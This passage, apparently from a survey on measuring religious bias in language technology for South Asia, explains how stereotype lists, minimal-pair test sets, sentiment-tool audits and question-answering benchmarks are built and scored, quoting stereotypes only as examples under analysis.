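Datasets often settle disagreements by majority vote. For *BD-SHS*, three annotators judged whether each comment was hate speech, and the majority decided. Suppose the annotators of such a dataset are a random sample of the population, and a community makes up a share m of it. The chance that its members are a majority of the three is

P = 3m²(1 − m) + m³

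| Minority | Share of population | Chance of at least two raters in three | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims in India | 15.4% | 6.4% | 39% |
| Hindus in Bangladesh | 8% | 1.8% | 22% |
| Hindus in Pakistan | 2.2% | 0.14% | 6% |

In Pakistan, Hindus would have at least two of the three raters' votes on about one comment in 700. Many people in the religious majority recognise contempt for other groups, but when they don't, the minority's objection almost never changes the outcome.

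High agreement among raters doesn't settle whether an association is harmful, because three people with the same prejudice could agree perfectly. The *BD-SHS* annotators reached a kappa of 0.658, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Jha and colleagues publish each rater's answer instead of a majority vote, so that users can set their own threshold. A user could count a comment as harmful if even one rater objects. As the last column shows, this rule would still fail for most comments unless researchers recruited members of the minority. It would also let one eccentric or malicious rater decide, so a better rule might require two objections from a panel drawn from the community that the comment describes.

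### Local norms, power and human rights

The hardest case for any standard of harm is a society where most people think contempt for a minority is normal. Researchers have proposed several standards, which lead to different conclusions in this case.

Sambasivan and colleagues argue that fairness in India must reflect the country's history and ideas of justice. Much fairness research uses concepts from US law. One common criterion, equal opportunity, requires a system to give qualified applicants from different groups the same chance of success. India's reservation system instead sets aside places in education and government jobs for communities that suffered discrimination, which can, by design, give equally qualified applicants different chances. A program that satisfies equal opportunity could therefore undermine the reservation system. Bhatt and colleagues agree, and warn that researchers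 who don't state their idea of fairness risk imposing Western values.

Neither group of researchers says the majority should decide. Sambasivan and colleagues want oppressed communities to help define what counts as fair, and warn that adapting a model to India can be "window dressing" if those communities have no say. One interviewee described AI engineers as mostly privileged, upper-caste men and asked, "Then it becomes fairness for who?"

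But "local norms" can mean several things. If the phrase means what most people accept, contempt for a minority is harmless wherever it is popular, and the standard fails. If it means a country's laws, the result depends on the country. India's constitution is secular and protects minorities, although the order of 1950 shows that its remedies have gaps. Pakistan's constitution has classified Ahmadis as non-Muslims since 1974, and a model that followed it would repeat the judgement that Ahmadis most object to. The standard gives the right answer in both countries only if "local norms" means the experience of the people with the lowest standing in that society.

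This is close to the view of Blodgett and colleagues, who connect harm to social hierarchy. They ask researchers to state which system behaviours are harmful, how, to whom and why. Their main example is African-American English, which some classifiers rate as more offensive than other English. In their view, these ratings do harm beyond the higher error rate, because they add to a long history of treating Black speakers as uneducated and could lead websites to delete their posts. By the same reasoning, in India, linking Muslims to terrorism is worse than an equally rude remark about a dominant group, because it supports existing discrimination.

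Popular contempt doesn't undermine this argument, because most people seeing nothing wrong may itself be a sign of the hierarchy. Placing a community in that hierarchy is harder. Hindus are dominant in India but not in Bangladesh, and a single Bengali model serves both countries. "Hindu" also covers both Brahmins and Dalits, whose scores in SPICE are three points apart. People in dominant groups can also be hurt. Wang and colleagues found that men experienced some errors that violated gender stereotypes as more harmful than women did, possibly because the errors threatened their masculinity. They conclude that harm can't be the only guide to what developers should correct.

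Others hold that some associations are wrong everywhere. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) proposes human rights as a foundation, which don't depend on majority opinion. India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the United States have all ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids religious discrimination. Its Article 20 requires states to ban advocacy of religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. On this view, calling Muslims terrorists in India, or Hindus traitors in Pakistan, is wrong however many people agree. The charge of imposing Western values is also weaker when the countries have accepted the rule themselves.

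Countries that agree on the principle can still disagree about particular cases. The United States ratified the covenant with a reservation that exempts it from Article 20 where the article would restrict free speech. Human rights are also too general to determine which words are insults in a particular culture. In India, for example, "missionary" can be an accusation, and "lower caste" demeans a Christian.

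Human rights therefore seem the best basis for deciding that contempt is wrong, because they are the only one of these standards that doesn't first require ranking communities or gauging local opinion. But applying them takes local knowledge, which members of the community in question are most likely to have. For an Indian dataset, this means asking Christians whether "missionary" is an insult and Muslims whether "butcher" is, and using the wider public's answers only to estimate how common each stereotype is.

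## How are local religious stereotypes collected and checked?

A bias test can find only the stereotypes on its list. Researchers have drawn up lists for India in four ways, which differ in who suggests a stereotype and who can reject it:

| Source | Who suggests stereotypes | Who checks them | Religious content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues | Researchers, using word lists | Three to six annotators | 1,296 pairs, six religions |
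| Dev and colleagues (SPICE) | 655 survey respondents, mostly students | Researchers, who discard unusable answers | At least 165 stereotypes |
| Jha and colleagues (SeeGULL) | Three language models | Three annotators from the region | None (nationalities and states) |
| Nawale and colleagues | 22 annotators | Five sociologists | About 20 stereotypes for each of 12 groups |

### Word lists judged by annotators

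Bhatt and colleagues started with six identity terms (Hindu, Muslim, Christian, Sikh, Buddhist and Jain) and took words for professions, school subjects, actions, behaviour, wealth, food and clothing from earlier research. Pairing every term with every word gave too many combinations to judge, so they kept only pairs that appeared in the same sentence in IndicCorp-en, a collection of 54 million sentences from Indian English-language news and magazines. They also dropped words that appeared with all six identity terms.

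Dropping words that appear with all six religious terms removes many that are not specific to one community, but it may also remove insults. In a corpus this large, a common word like "violent" could easily appear at least once with every religion, even if journalists used it mostly about one. The pair "Muslim" and "terrorist" is in the dataset only because at least one of the other five terms never appeared in the same sentence as "terrorist".

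The annotators first did a pilot round in which they had to justify every answer. Three of them then judged whether each pair was a widely held stereotype, or answered that they were unsure. If at least two recognised the stereotype, the pair went to a second round with the other three annotators. Of the 1,296 religion pairs, 604 (47 per cent) were recognised by at least one annotator, 229 by at least two and 52 (4 per cent) by at least three. For regional groups such as Biharis, only 19 per cent of the pairs were recognised by at least one annotator.

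These totals depend heavily on which people a researcher asks. A pair went to the second round only if at least two of the first three annotators recognised it, so all 229 pairs that finished with two or more votes had been through both rounds. Of these, 177 finished with exactly two votes, so none of the second three annotators recognised them. If those three had gone first and given the same answers, all 177 pairs would have stopped there with a score of 0.

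Two of the annotators came from the North-East, two from central India, and one each from the west and the south. Bhatt and colleagues also report the annotators' gender but not their religion, so readers cannot tell whether the three who recognised "terrorist" as a stereotype of Muslims were Muslims who had been called terrorists or outsiders who had heard others say it. The researchers also tried to collect stereotypes about caste and gender identity, but the results were unreliable, possibly because the annotators didn't know the marginalised groups well enough. Stereotypes about small religious communities such as Jains and Buddhists may be unreliable for the same reason.

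The method also misses stereotypes that people say but rarely publish. A slur that is common in Hindi conversation but absent from English-language news would never reach the annotators. A stereotype that takes a whole phrase to express wouldn't reach them either, because each pair contains only one word besides the group's name.

### An open survey

For SPICE, Dev and colleagues asked people to supply both the group and the stereotype. Respondents read a definition with a few examples, then entered between 5 and 15 stereotypes they knew. They received 1,000 rupees for about half an hour's work. One of the examples was "Jains are vegetarian", so the researchers had suggested at least one religious stereotype to every respondent before they answered.

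They recruited at government-run and government-aided universities, where reserved places bring in students from disadvantaged castes. In each of four regions they distributed 100 surveys in a city and 100 in a suburban area, and 655 of the 800 responses were usable. They rejected a response if more than two of its entries had the same fault, such as copying the instructional video, describing an object instead of people, or giving a synonym ("advocates are lawyers").

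The respondents named about 500 groups that earlier lists of Indian stereotypes had left out. Some combined religion with gender or region. For example, respondents described Muslim women as "oppressed" and Kashmiri Pandits, the Hindu minority of the Kashmir Valley, as "victims". A list built from six religions can't include either group. The count of 165 religious stereotypes is a minimum, because Dev and colleagues searched for 13 words such as "Hindus" and "Islam", which would have missed an entry about Kashmiri Pandits or Parsis.

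The sample was much less varied than the list of groups, with 92.5 per cent of respondents aged 18 to 24. All of them wrote in English, which in India often goes with privilege, and none of the surveys went to the North-East. Only 6 per cent said they belonged to the Scheduled Castes and 4 per cent to the Scheduled Tribes, the official category for India's indigenous communities. These groups made up 16.6 and 8.6 per cent of the population in the 2011 census. Some respondents didn't state their caste, but recruiting where places are reserved for these groups probably did not produce a representative sample.

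Nobody checked the stereotypes with a second group of people, so one person's entry was enough to put a stereotype on the list. The number of people who submitted a stereotype is also a poor guide to how common it is. Of the 18 respondents who described Hindus as "devotional", 17 were in the urban sample from Andhra Pradesh, though Indians elsewhere surely know this stereotype too. The students in that sample may have compared answers, or the way the local coordinator presented the survey may have prompted them.

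Later work shows how to reach older people and people who don't write English. For *SAFARI*, Verma, Ammah and colleagues (2026) interviewed 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa by telephone, in each person's preferred language. Participants ranged in age from 18 to over 65. Each could give up to three stereotypes per group, and rated how common and how offensive each one was.

In the phone interviews, the interviewers wrote the answers down in English, except in Swahili, and linguists later translated them back. The interviewers noticed that stereotypes often became less offensive in English. Indian students who translated Hindi or Telugu insults into English for SPICE may have softened them in the same way.

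### Stereotypes suggested by language models

Jha and colleagues built SeeGULL by giving three language models, PaLM, GPT-3 and T0, two known stereotypes at a time, such as "German, practical" and "British, domineering". The models continued the list and produced 80,977 different candidates. The researchers then ranked these by a salience score:

salience = (how often the models gave the word for a country) × (how rare the word was across the region)

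For each region of the world, three annotators who lived there judged each of the 1,000 highest-ranked candidate stereotypes. Of the stereotypes about nationalities, 7,750 were recognised by at least one annotator and 1,171 by all three.

This method produces a long list cheaply, at about 50 cents per judged pair. Jha and colleagues write that it could be extended to religion, but some of its weaknesses would become more serious for India. The models can generate only what they have learned from text, and the starting examples influence what they generate. For Indian states, those examples came from a 1966 survey of 238 people and from Bhatt and colleagues, so the new list has some of the same gaps as those earlier lists. The salience score would also rank an insult lower if the models applied it to Muslims, Christians and Buddhists than if they applied it to only one community.

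The choice of annotators would need the most care. Jha and colleagues expected people who belong to a group, or know it well, to be more aware of the stereotypes about it. But their annotators for South Asia all lived in India, even though they defined the region to include Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nepal. People in India therefore decided which stereotypes of Pakistanis counted as known "in the region". If researchers chose annotators for religious stereotypes just as loosely, Hindus could end up deciding which stereotypes of Muslims count as known.

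Newer work has the same difficulty. *StereoTales* (2026) had models write stories, extracted the associations in them, and asked people in the United Kingdom to judge those associations. A study of religion in India would need Indian judges. The researchers have published the software for the human study so that others can repeat it elsewhere.

### Working with sociologists

Nawale and colleagues combined their annotators' personal experience with the judgement of sociologists. The religious stereotypes on their list fall under five themes: beliefs and practices, social and cultural identity, gender and family, politics, and openness to change. The list covers 12 groups, including Shias, Sunnis, Sufis and Bohras, as well as Parsis and Baha'is, whom the other lists largely ignore.

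The dataset's religious groups overlap. Most Indian Muslims are Sunni, but "Muslim" and "Sunni" are separate entries, and some of the tests make a model choose between them. The dataset has no equivalent entries for branches of Hinduism because it treats caste as a separate category. It also leaves out combined identities such as Muslim women, although the SPICE survey recorded stereotypes about them.

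To test models for the listed stereotypes, Nawale and colleagues turned each one into short scenarios. They wrote 50 examples for each type of task and had GPT-4o produce the rest. For the stereotype that Hindus are intolerant of other religions, GPT-4o wrote about an interfaith meeting in a park where two people argue over religious symbols. The researchers make one person a Hindu and the other a member of another group, then ask the model who probably started the argument. Nothing in the scenario indicates who did, so a model that usually picks the Hindu is relying on the stereotype.

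Human reviewers rejected 7 per cent of the stereotype scenarios with a question about who was responsible, and 14 per cent of those with a question about which of two versions of an event is more plausible. Some of the rejected scenarios had no slot for the name of a group, and others didn't make clear which stereotype they were about. The reviewers could remove bad scenarios, but most of the settings in which the stereotypes appear still came from GPT-4o.

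The sociologists' main contribution was to decide which stereotypes have consequences for society, which can't be determined by counting votes. But their approval doesn't show how many Indians know a stereotype, and Nawale and colleagues accept that members of a group may disagree with the stereotypes listed for it.

The four methods have different weaknesses, so combining them would help. Researchers could collect suggestions by interviewing people of all ages in their own languages. A separate panel, including several members of the community concerned, could then judge every suggestion, with each judge's religion recorded. Sociologists could then pick out the most damaging stereotypes, though the whole process would cost far more than 50 cents a pair.

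Merging existing lists of stereotypes is cheaper than collecting new ones, but harder than it looks. *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations* (2025) describes an attempt to fit about 20 examples from each of five datasets into one scheme. Part of the scheme sorts traits by warmth and competence, two qualities that psychologists often use to describe stereotypes, but vegetarianism, as a religious practice, did not fit either.

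### Checking stereotypes against text

Researchers can check whether a listed stereotype appears in the text that models learn from. Bhatt and colleagues counted the sentences in IndicCorp-en and Wikipedia that contained both halves of each pair. Pairs that more annotators had recognised appeared in more sentences on average. But a single pair can strongly affect an average. When they repeated the check with stereotypes from a 1977 study of Bombay students, one religious pair was so frequent in IndicCorp-en that it reversed the result.

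Raw counts are also misleading because a frequently mentioned group shares more sentences with almost every word. Dev and colleagues found "Hindu" and "religious" together in 1,310 Wikipedia sentences, far more than they found for "Jain" and "vegetarian", but this doesn't mean that the first link is stronger. One has to compare each count with the number expected if the group and the word were unrelated. A common measure for this is normalised pointwise mutual information (nPMI):

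nPMI(g, t) = log[p(g, t) / (p(g) × p(t))] / (−log p(g, t))

Here p(g) is the share of sentences that mention the group g, p(t) is the share that contain the trait word t, and p(g, t) is the share that contain both. The result is 0 if they appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if neither ever appears without the other. The following figures come from an invented corpus of one million sentences:

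| Pair | Sentences with the group | Sentences with the word | Sentences with both | Expected by chance | nPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian, poor | 20,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 0.00 |
| Muslim, terrorist | 10,000 | 2,000 | 60 | 20 | 0.11 |
| Jain, vegetarian | 500 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.26 |

The pair with the highest raw count has no association, and the pair with the lowest raw count has the strongest association. Bhatt and colleagues found similar trends when they used nPMI, so the frequency of the groups' names probably doesn't explain their result. They also found similar trends when they counted only words within two places of the group's name, which excludes many sentences that mention a group and a trait separately. The published SPICE counts are raw, so they can't show which stereotypes Wikipedia reinforces most.

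The adjustment works badly for very small groups. If the invented corpus mentioned Parsis in only 50 sentences, and one of these contained "vegetarian", the pair would be 20 times as frequent as expected. That is the same ratio as for Jains, but it is based on one sentence instead of ten.

### Checking whether models repeat them

A stereotype can be common in a corpus without affecting a model's answers, so researchers also test models directly. Bhatt and colleagues gave MuRIL and mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, sentences with a blank to fill, such as "Muslims are most likely to work as …", and recorded whether the stereotypical word was among each model's top five predictions. Stereotypes that more annotators had recognised generally appeared more often, though mBERT's rate dipped slightly for those recognised by three or more. MuRIL produced more of the stereotypes than mBERT, which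 the researchers attribute to its Indian training data.

This test doesn't compare religions with one another. If a model predicted "farmer" for every community, the test would count each pair containing "farmer" as a learned stereotype, even though the model treated all communities alike. A better measure would subtract how often the model predicts the same word for the other religions.

Dev and colleagues instead used the sentence-pair test described earlier, which counts how often a model wrongly infers a trait from a person's religion. They included only the religious stereotypes among the 500 that respondents submitted most often. The error rate was 18.3 per cent for BART, 24.4 per cent for RoBERTa, and 28 to 29 per cent for ELECTRA and XLNet.

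Some of these errors are less worrying than others. All four models inferred "religious" and "devotional" from "Hindu". This is strictly a mistake, since a Hindu may not be devout, but it is close to ordinary knowledge about what the word means. All four also inferred "lower caste" from "Christian", which is more harmful. A single percentage for all religious stereotypes does not show this difference. Nor would a low percentage show that a model is free of religious stereotypes, because the test covers only those that the respondents thought of.

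These four models date from 2019 and 2020, but newer ones make the same kind of error. Verma and colleagues ran a version of the test with their African stereotypes, most of which concern ethnicity and gender. They tested an older and a newer model from each of three companies on stereotypes from four countries. In English, the rate ranged from 2.5 per cent for GPT-4o on South African stereotypes to 36.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro on Kenyan ones, and the newer model had the higher rate in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

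## How are test sentences built that differ only in religion?

The usual method is to write a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the word that signals religion, and compare a program's outputs for them. Any difference in the output must come from that word. But the word may also suggest a country, a social class or a historical fact, so the difference isn't always religious bias.

### Swapping one word in a real sentence

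BIBED, the Bengali test set that Das and colleagues published in 2023, contains 11,724 Hindu–Muslim pairs. They started from an existing collection of Bengali sentences from Wikipedia, Banglapedia (the national encyclopedia of Bangladesh), classic literature, Bangladeshi laws and the website of Human Rights Watch. They searched it for *hindu* and for two words for "Muslim", *muslim* and *musalman*, and replaced each with a word for the other religion. They left out sentences that named both religions, because a swap could have turned them into nonsense such as "Muslims attacked Muslims". This rule doesn't exclude sentences that refer to religion in other ways, such as "The Hindu priest lit a lamp before the goddess", which would be absurd with "Muslim" in place of "Hindu".

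Das and colleagues checked a random sample of the pairs, but only for grammar, and a grammar check doesn't catch pairs whose sentences contradict each other. In one of their published examples, the original sentence states that Panam, an old merchant settlement in Bangladesh, has always been a mainly Hindu area, while the new version states that it has always been mainly Muslim.

Whether this matters depends on the test. A sentiment classifier should score only the tone of a sentence, and the two sentences about Panam have the same tone. Other tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to the two versions. A model that has learned the history of Panam should assign the true version a higher probability, and the test would count this as bias. If a set contained an equal number of true sentences about each religion, these differences would tend to cancel out, but researchers would have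 to check the balance.

### Names and family words

BIBED also has 1,200 short sentences that signal religion and gender without naming either. Das and colleagues wrote twelve templates, such as "<Person> is an honest person" and "I saw <person> in the market". They filled each template in turn with 20 names and 5 kinship words for each of four groups: Hindu women, Hindu men, Muslim women and Muslim men.

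These sentences are not minimal pairs in the strict sense, because Saraswati Ghosh has no exact Muslim counterpart. Researchers can compare only the averages of the groups. The kinship words do correspond one to one, so 120 true pairs could be made from them. Besides the words for sisters and aunts described earlier, the list includes these:

| Relative | Usual Hindu word | Usual Muslim word |
|---|---|---|
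| Elder brother | *dada* | *miabhai* |
| Elder brother's wife | *boudi* | *bhabi* |
| Father's sister | *pisi* | *phupu* |
| Father's younger brother | *khura* | *chacha* |
| Mother's sister's husband | *meso* | *khalu* |

Much of this vocabulary comes from *The Hindu and Muslim dialects of Bengali* (Dil, 1973), Afia Dil's 1972 doctoral thesis at Stanford University. To find words that differed between the two communities, Dil asked people how they would say basic English words in Bengali.

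Many of the names on the 1972 list had become old-fashioned, so Das and colleagues added current ones from the published admission results of a large Bangladeshi university. They shuffled first, middle and last names so that no real applicant's full name would appear. The lead author, who was born into a low-caste Hindu family in Bangladesh, then drew on experience to sort the names by religion and gender.

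The other problem was the excess of dominant-caste surnames described earlier. Das and colleagues added names from underprivileged castes, so the final list of 40 Hindu names includes a Joldas, a surname of fishing families, and a Karmaker, a blacksmith's name, as well as a Banerjee and a Chatterjee. This makes a low average score for the Hindu names harder to attribute to caste than it would be if all the names were Brahmin. They describe no similar check of social class for the Muslim names. A program might also react to the length of a name, because all the Hindu names have at least two parts, while the Muslim names "Abdullah", "Nurjehan" and "Shamsuddin" have only one.

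The same kinship words can test knowledge instead of sentiment. *BanglaSocialBench* (2026) describes a family as Hindu or Muslim, asks a model for the right word for a relative, and counts how often the model uses the other community's word. A chi-square test checks whether one mistake is more common than the other. Suppose a model used Hindu words for Muslim families 30 times and made the opposite mistake 10 times. An even split would be 20 and 20, so χ² = (30 − 20)²/20 + (10 − 20)²/20 = 10. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 600 tests. The comparison is fair only if the model had the same number of opportunities to make each mistake.

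### Words that signal more than religion

A further 8,834 pairs in BIBED use everyday words such as *pani* and *jol*, which Das and colleagues label by nationality.

The usual rule is that Bengali Hindus prefer words from Sanskrit and Bengali Muslims prefer words from Persian and Arabic, but it has exceptions. It holds for "bath", where the Indian word *snan* comes from Sanskrit and the Bangladeshi *gosol* from Arabic. For "wind", however, the Indian word *haoa* came from Arabic through Persian, while the Bangladeshi *batas* has Sanskrit roots. Even *pani*, the supposedly Muslim word for water, comes from Sanskrit. The words for "rainbow" do differ in their religious associations, although the dataset labels them by country. Many speakers understand the Indian word *ramdhonu* as the bow of the god Rama, while the Bangladeshi *rongdhonu* means "bow of colours".

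Class is involved too, because the speech of upper-caste Hindu landlords in western Bengal became the written standard when printing arrived. If a program rates a sentence with *gosol* lower than one with *snan*, the difference may come from the word's association with Islam, with Bangladesh or with a less prestigious dialect.

Combining each name with each word for water would help separate the effect of religion from that of country or dialect. A researcher could write one sentence in four versions, with either Abdur Rahman or Saraswati Ghosh drinking either *jol* or *pani*. If the score changes with the name regardless of the word, religion is the more likely cause, while a score that changes only with the word points more to country or dialect. The test would then also include Hindus in Bangladesh and Muslims in West Bengal.

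### An audit of Bengali sentiment tools

Das, Guha and colleagues (2024), in *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing*, used BIBED to audit 13 Bengali sentiment tools from public software collections. They converted every tool's output to a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) and compared the scores for Hindu and Muslim sentences with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test takes the difference within each pair, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether those in one direction outweigh those in the other. With more than 11,000 pairs, even a trivial difference could be statistically significant. They therefore set a strict threshold (p below 0.0025), split the data into ten equal parts, repeated the test on each part, and counted a tool as biased only if at least eight of the ten results were significant.

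| Result for religion | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Hindu sentences consistently scored lower | 5 |
| Muslim sentences consistently scored lower | 4 |
| Occasional differences | 2 |
| No difference in any of the ten tests | 2 |

Most of the tools were biased, but not in the same direction. A website that used one to moderate comments could disadvantage either community, and its owners would probably not know which. The counts measure how consistently each tool favored one religion, not how strongly.

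A single pair of sentences can misrepresent a tool's overall bias. One tool scored "I talked to elder sister yesterday" at 0.00003 with the Hindu word *didi* and at 0.99 with the Muslim word *apa*, but it scored Muslim sentences lower over the whole dataset. The kinship words and names had little influence on the overall result because the researchers averaged the scores for those sentences before adding them to the thousands of swapped pairs. The audit therefore mostly measures how the words "Hindu" and "Muslim" affect scores.

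The researchers also tested whether a tool's bias matched its developers' religion. Both tools with Hindu developers favoured Hindus. Of the five with Muslim developers, two favoured Muslims, one favoured Hindus and two had no consistent bias. The relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), but seven tools are too few to rule out a link.

In a follow-up, *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, Das, Guha and Semaan (2025) built the classifiers themselves by training two language models, the multilingual mBERT and the Bengali BanglaBERT, on each of 19 Bengali sentiment datasets. Of the resulting 38 classifiers, 61 per cent gave higher scores to Muslim sentences and 24 per cent to Hindu sentences. This difference is clearer than in the first audit, and it agrees with the reversed result for Bengali embeddings. But because the classifiers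 share two base models and 19 datasets, they provide much weaker evidence than 38 independent classifiers would.

Classifiers built on BanglaBERT were generally less biased than those built on mBERT. The audit did not test whether the scores were correct, and some were clearly wrong. One mBERT classifier scored "Water is an important element of the environment" at 0.98 when the word for water was *pani* and 0.11 when it was *jol*. The sentence expresses no feeling in either version, so the classifier had probably learned a chance pattern in its training data.

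### One sentence in six versions

Comparing only two religions can't show whether a program treats both of them badly. The sentiment test of Bhatt and colleagues avoids this problem by putting each of six religious terms into every sentence and having the program rate each version. Of the 1,200 sentences, 200 originally contained each term, so that topics typical of one religion wouldn't dominate.

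"Muslim" and "Hindu" both lowered the scores, while "Jain" and "Christian" raised them, so a test limited to Hindu–Muslim pairs could have made the classifier look nearly fair to both groups. The same experiment with 1,050 sentences about caste found lower scores for "Dalit" and "OBC" (Other Backward Classes, an official category of disadvantaged castes).

The size of the religious effect is harder to interpret than its direction. Bhatt and colleagues applied a sentiment classifier trained on sentences from English film reviews to Indian news. Swapping religious terms in news sentences can also alter names that should stay the same. Changing the name of *The Hindu*, a major Indian newspaper, to "The Jain" would not test for religious bias. A reader would need to know how often this happened, and how many sentences became false or absurd, before treating a small shift in sentiment as evidence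 of prejudice.

### Which version does a model find more probable?

Researchers can also check, as in the Konkani study, whether a language model gives a stereotype a higher probability than the alternative. For *INDIAN-BHED*, Khandelwal, Tonneau and colleagues (2024) wrote 123 English test items on religion in India. One pair is "The violent community is Muslim" and "The violent community is Buddhist". About 60 per cent of the items concern stereotypes of Muslims, and the rest concern Hindus and smaller religions. The team drew on earlier research and hate-speech datasets, then asked three professors in India to review the list. The professors had the team add the accusation that Muslim men trick Hindu women into marriage and remove the claim that Muslims are artistic, which the professors considered a debatable stereotype.

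Comparing the raw probabilities would be unfair, because "Muslim" is a more common word than "Buddhist" in most text. For models that write text from left to right, Khandelwal and colleagues correct for this with the conditional log-likelihood:

CLL = ln P(sentence) − ln P(word)

Here P(sentence) is the probability of the whole sentence, and P(word) is the probability of the group's name without any context. Subtracting the logarithms is the same as dividing the first probability by the second. In this invented example, the correction reverses the result:

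| Version | P(sentence) | P(word) | P(sentence) / P(word) | CLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | −15.42 |
| Buddhist | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | −15.02 |

The Muslim sentence is more than twice as probable, but only because the word "Muslim" is four times as common. After correcting for this, the Buddhist version scores 1.5 times as high as the Muslim one, so the pair does not count as stereotyped. The bias score is again the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence scores higher, and 50 per cent is neutral.

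Of the ten models tested, all now old, the seven that generate text scored between 65.0 per cent (LLaMA-2 7B) and 75.6 per cent (Mistral 7B) on religion. Random choices on 123 items would give between about 41 and 59 per cent in 19 tests out of 20, so chance is unlikely to explain these scores. The three BERT-type models scored 52.3 to 55.1 per cent, within that range. They may be less biased, but Khandelwal and colleagues scored them with a different formula, which could partly explain the gap.

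An overall score can hide large differences between religions. GPT-2 preferred the stereotype in 72.4 per cent of the items, but its bias was almost entirely against Muslims. Three quarters of the stereotypes it preferred were negative ones about Muslims, who are the subject of about 60 per cent of the items. It must therefore have preferred the stereotype in roughly 90 per cent of the items about Muslims and 45 per cent of the others.

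The researchers could not see GPT-3.5's probabilities, so they asked it to fill each blank with one of two words and took the majority of three answers. They split neutral answers, including refusals, equally between the two sides, which pulls the score towards 50 per cent. If a model picked the stereotype 50 times, picked the alternative 10 times and refused 40 times, its score would be 70 per cent, although it picked the stereotype 83 per cent of the time when it made a choice. GPT-3.5 scored 70.5 per cent, so its choices may have been more one-sided than its score suggests.

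Khandelwal and colleagues doubt that 50 per cent is always the right target when groups differ greatly in size. Some items also depend on facts. After the correction, LLaMA-2 assigned "The victims were Hindus" 89 times the probability of "The victims were Muslims", and the dataset counts the first as the stereotype. Without knowing which event the sentence refers to, nobody can tell which version is true. A strong preference for either is still suspicious, but it is a different kind of evidence from a preference for "violent" with "Muslim".

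### Does a score near 50 mean fairness or ignorance?

IndiBias makes it possible to compare bias in English and Hindi. Sahoo and colleagues dropped the religion pairs from CrowS-Pairs, an American test set, because most of them concerned Christians and Jews. They had chatbots suggest ten good and ten bad traits for each Indian religion, kept those that at least two of three annotators recognised as stereotypes, and had chatbots write sentences about those stereotypes. Four people then corrected the sentences and made them into pairs. This produced about 160 religion pairs in English, which the team translated into Hindi. They also tried to remove pairs in which one sentence contradicts reality, a step missing from BIBED.

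For BERT-type models, the score covers only the words that the two versions share. In "The violent community is Muslim", a program hides "The", "violent", "community" and "is" one at a time, and the model estimates the probability of each from the rest of the sentence. The sentence's score is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. The religious group's name is never hidden, so its frequency affects the score less. For mT5, mGPT and Bloom, the score is the average log-probability of the whole sentence, which doesn't correct for common names.

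The religion scores were:

| Model | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| MuRIL | 61.3% | 59.5% |
| IndicBERT | 61.7% | 59.6% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 63.5% | 46.6% |
| Bernice | 49.0% | 49.2% |
| mBART | 59.5% | 62.0% |
| mT5 | 52.2% | 55.2% |
| mGPT | 59.3% | 53.7% |
| Bloom | 59.3% | 52.0% |

With about 160 pairs, random choices would usually give scores between 42 and 58 per cent. Six of the eight models score above that range in English, but only three do in Hindi. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that English training text may contain more religious bias from around the world.

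Another possibility is that some models understood the Hindi sentences less well. If a model understands a share k of the pairs, prefers the stereotype in a share b of those, and guesses the rest, its expected score is

score = k × b + (1 − k) × 50%

Suppose a model picks the stereotype in 80 per cent of the pairs it can interpret and picks at random in the rest. If it can interpret 40 per cent of the pairs, it scores 62 per cent. If it can interpret only 10 per cent, it scores 53 per cent and looks almost unbiased, although its bias in the pairs it can interpret is the same.

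The table partly supports this explanation. MuRIL and IndicBERT, which were built for Indian languages, scored almost the same in both languages, while XLM-RoBERTa, mGPT and Bloom moved towards or past 50 in Hindi. But mBART and mT5 scored higher in Hindi, so poor Hindi can't explain every difference. Sahoo and colleagues could have tested the explanation directly by pairing each Hindi sentence with a meaningless one, as Barbosa and colleagues did in Konkani.

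Unsuitable test items can also produce scores near 50. *BanStereoSet* (2024) took its religion items from StereoSet, another American test set, and tested four chat models in Bengali and in English by having them choose between answers. Religion scores were 45 to 60 per cent in Bengali and 46 to 55 per cent in English, so poor Bengali is unlikely to be the main reason they were low. On caste items taken from IndiBias, GPT-4o chose the stereotype 76 per cent of the time in Bengali. The models may have been less prejudiced about religion than about caste, or the American items may have missed the religious stereotypes that matter in Bengal.

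## How are question-answering tests adapted to another society?

People mostly use chat models by asking them questions, so researchers also test whether the models' answers rely on stereotypes. *BBQ* (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering), by Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), introduced the usual method. It tests for stereotypes from the United States, and Parrish and colleagues warn that a good result is no evidence that a model would look unbiased in another culture. Researchers in several Asian countries have since adapted the test, and they often had to discard or replace much of the material on religion.

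### A question the text can't answer

Each BBQ template describes two people from different groups. Suppose a researcher wants to test the stereotype that Hindus are dishonest, and writes, "A Hindu shopkeeper and a Muslim shopkeeper were at the market when a customer's purse disappeared." The model reads this context and a question, which asks either who took the purse or who helped the customer look for it. It can answer the Hindu, the Muslim or "unknown". The context is ambiguous because it doesn't settle either question, so the right answer to both is "unknown".

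A longer version adds evidence, for example that the Hindu hid the purse while the Muslim helped to search for it. Another version swaps the two roles. Both versions contain the answer, so a model that reads them properly should do equally well whether the evidence confirms or contradicts the stereotype.

The paired questions help to separate prejudice from a general tendency to give one answer. A model that answers "the Hindu" to both questions may just be more likely to produce that word, while a model that picks the Hindu as the thief and the Muslim as the helper is following the stereotype.

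### Turning the answers into a score

For the ambiguous questions, the BBQ score is

score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / answers that name a person − 1)

Accuracy here is the share of "unknown" answers. Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions with 60 "unknowns", 30 stereotyped answers and 10 answers that go against the stereotype. Its accuracy is 0.6, and 30 of the 40 answers that name a person are stereotyped, so the score is

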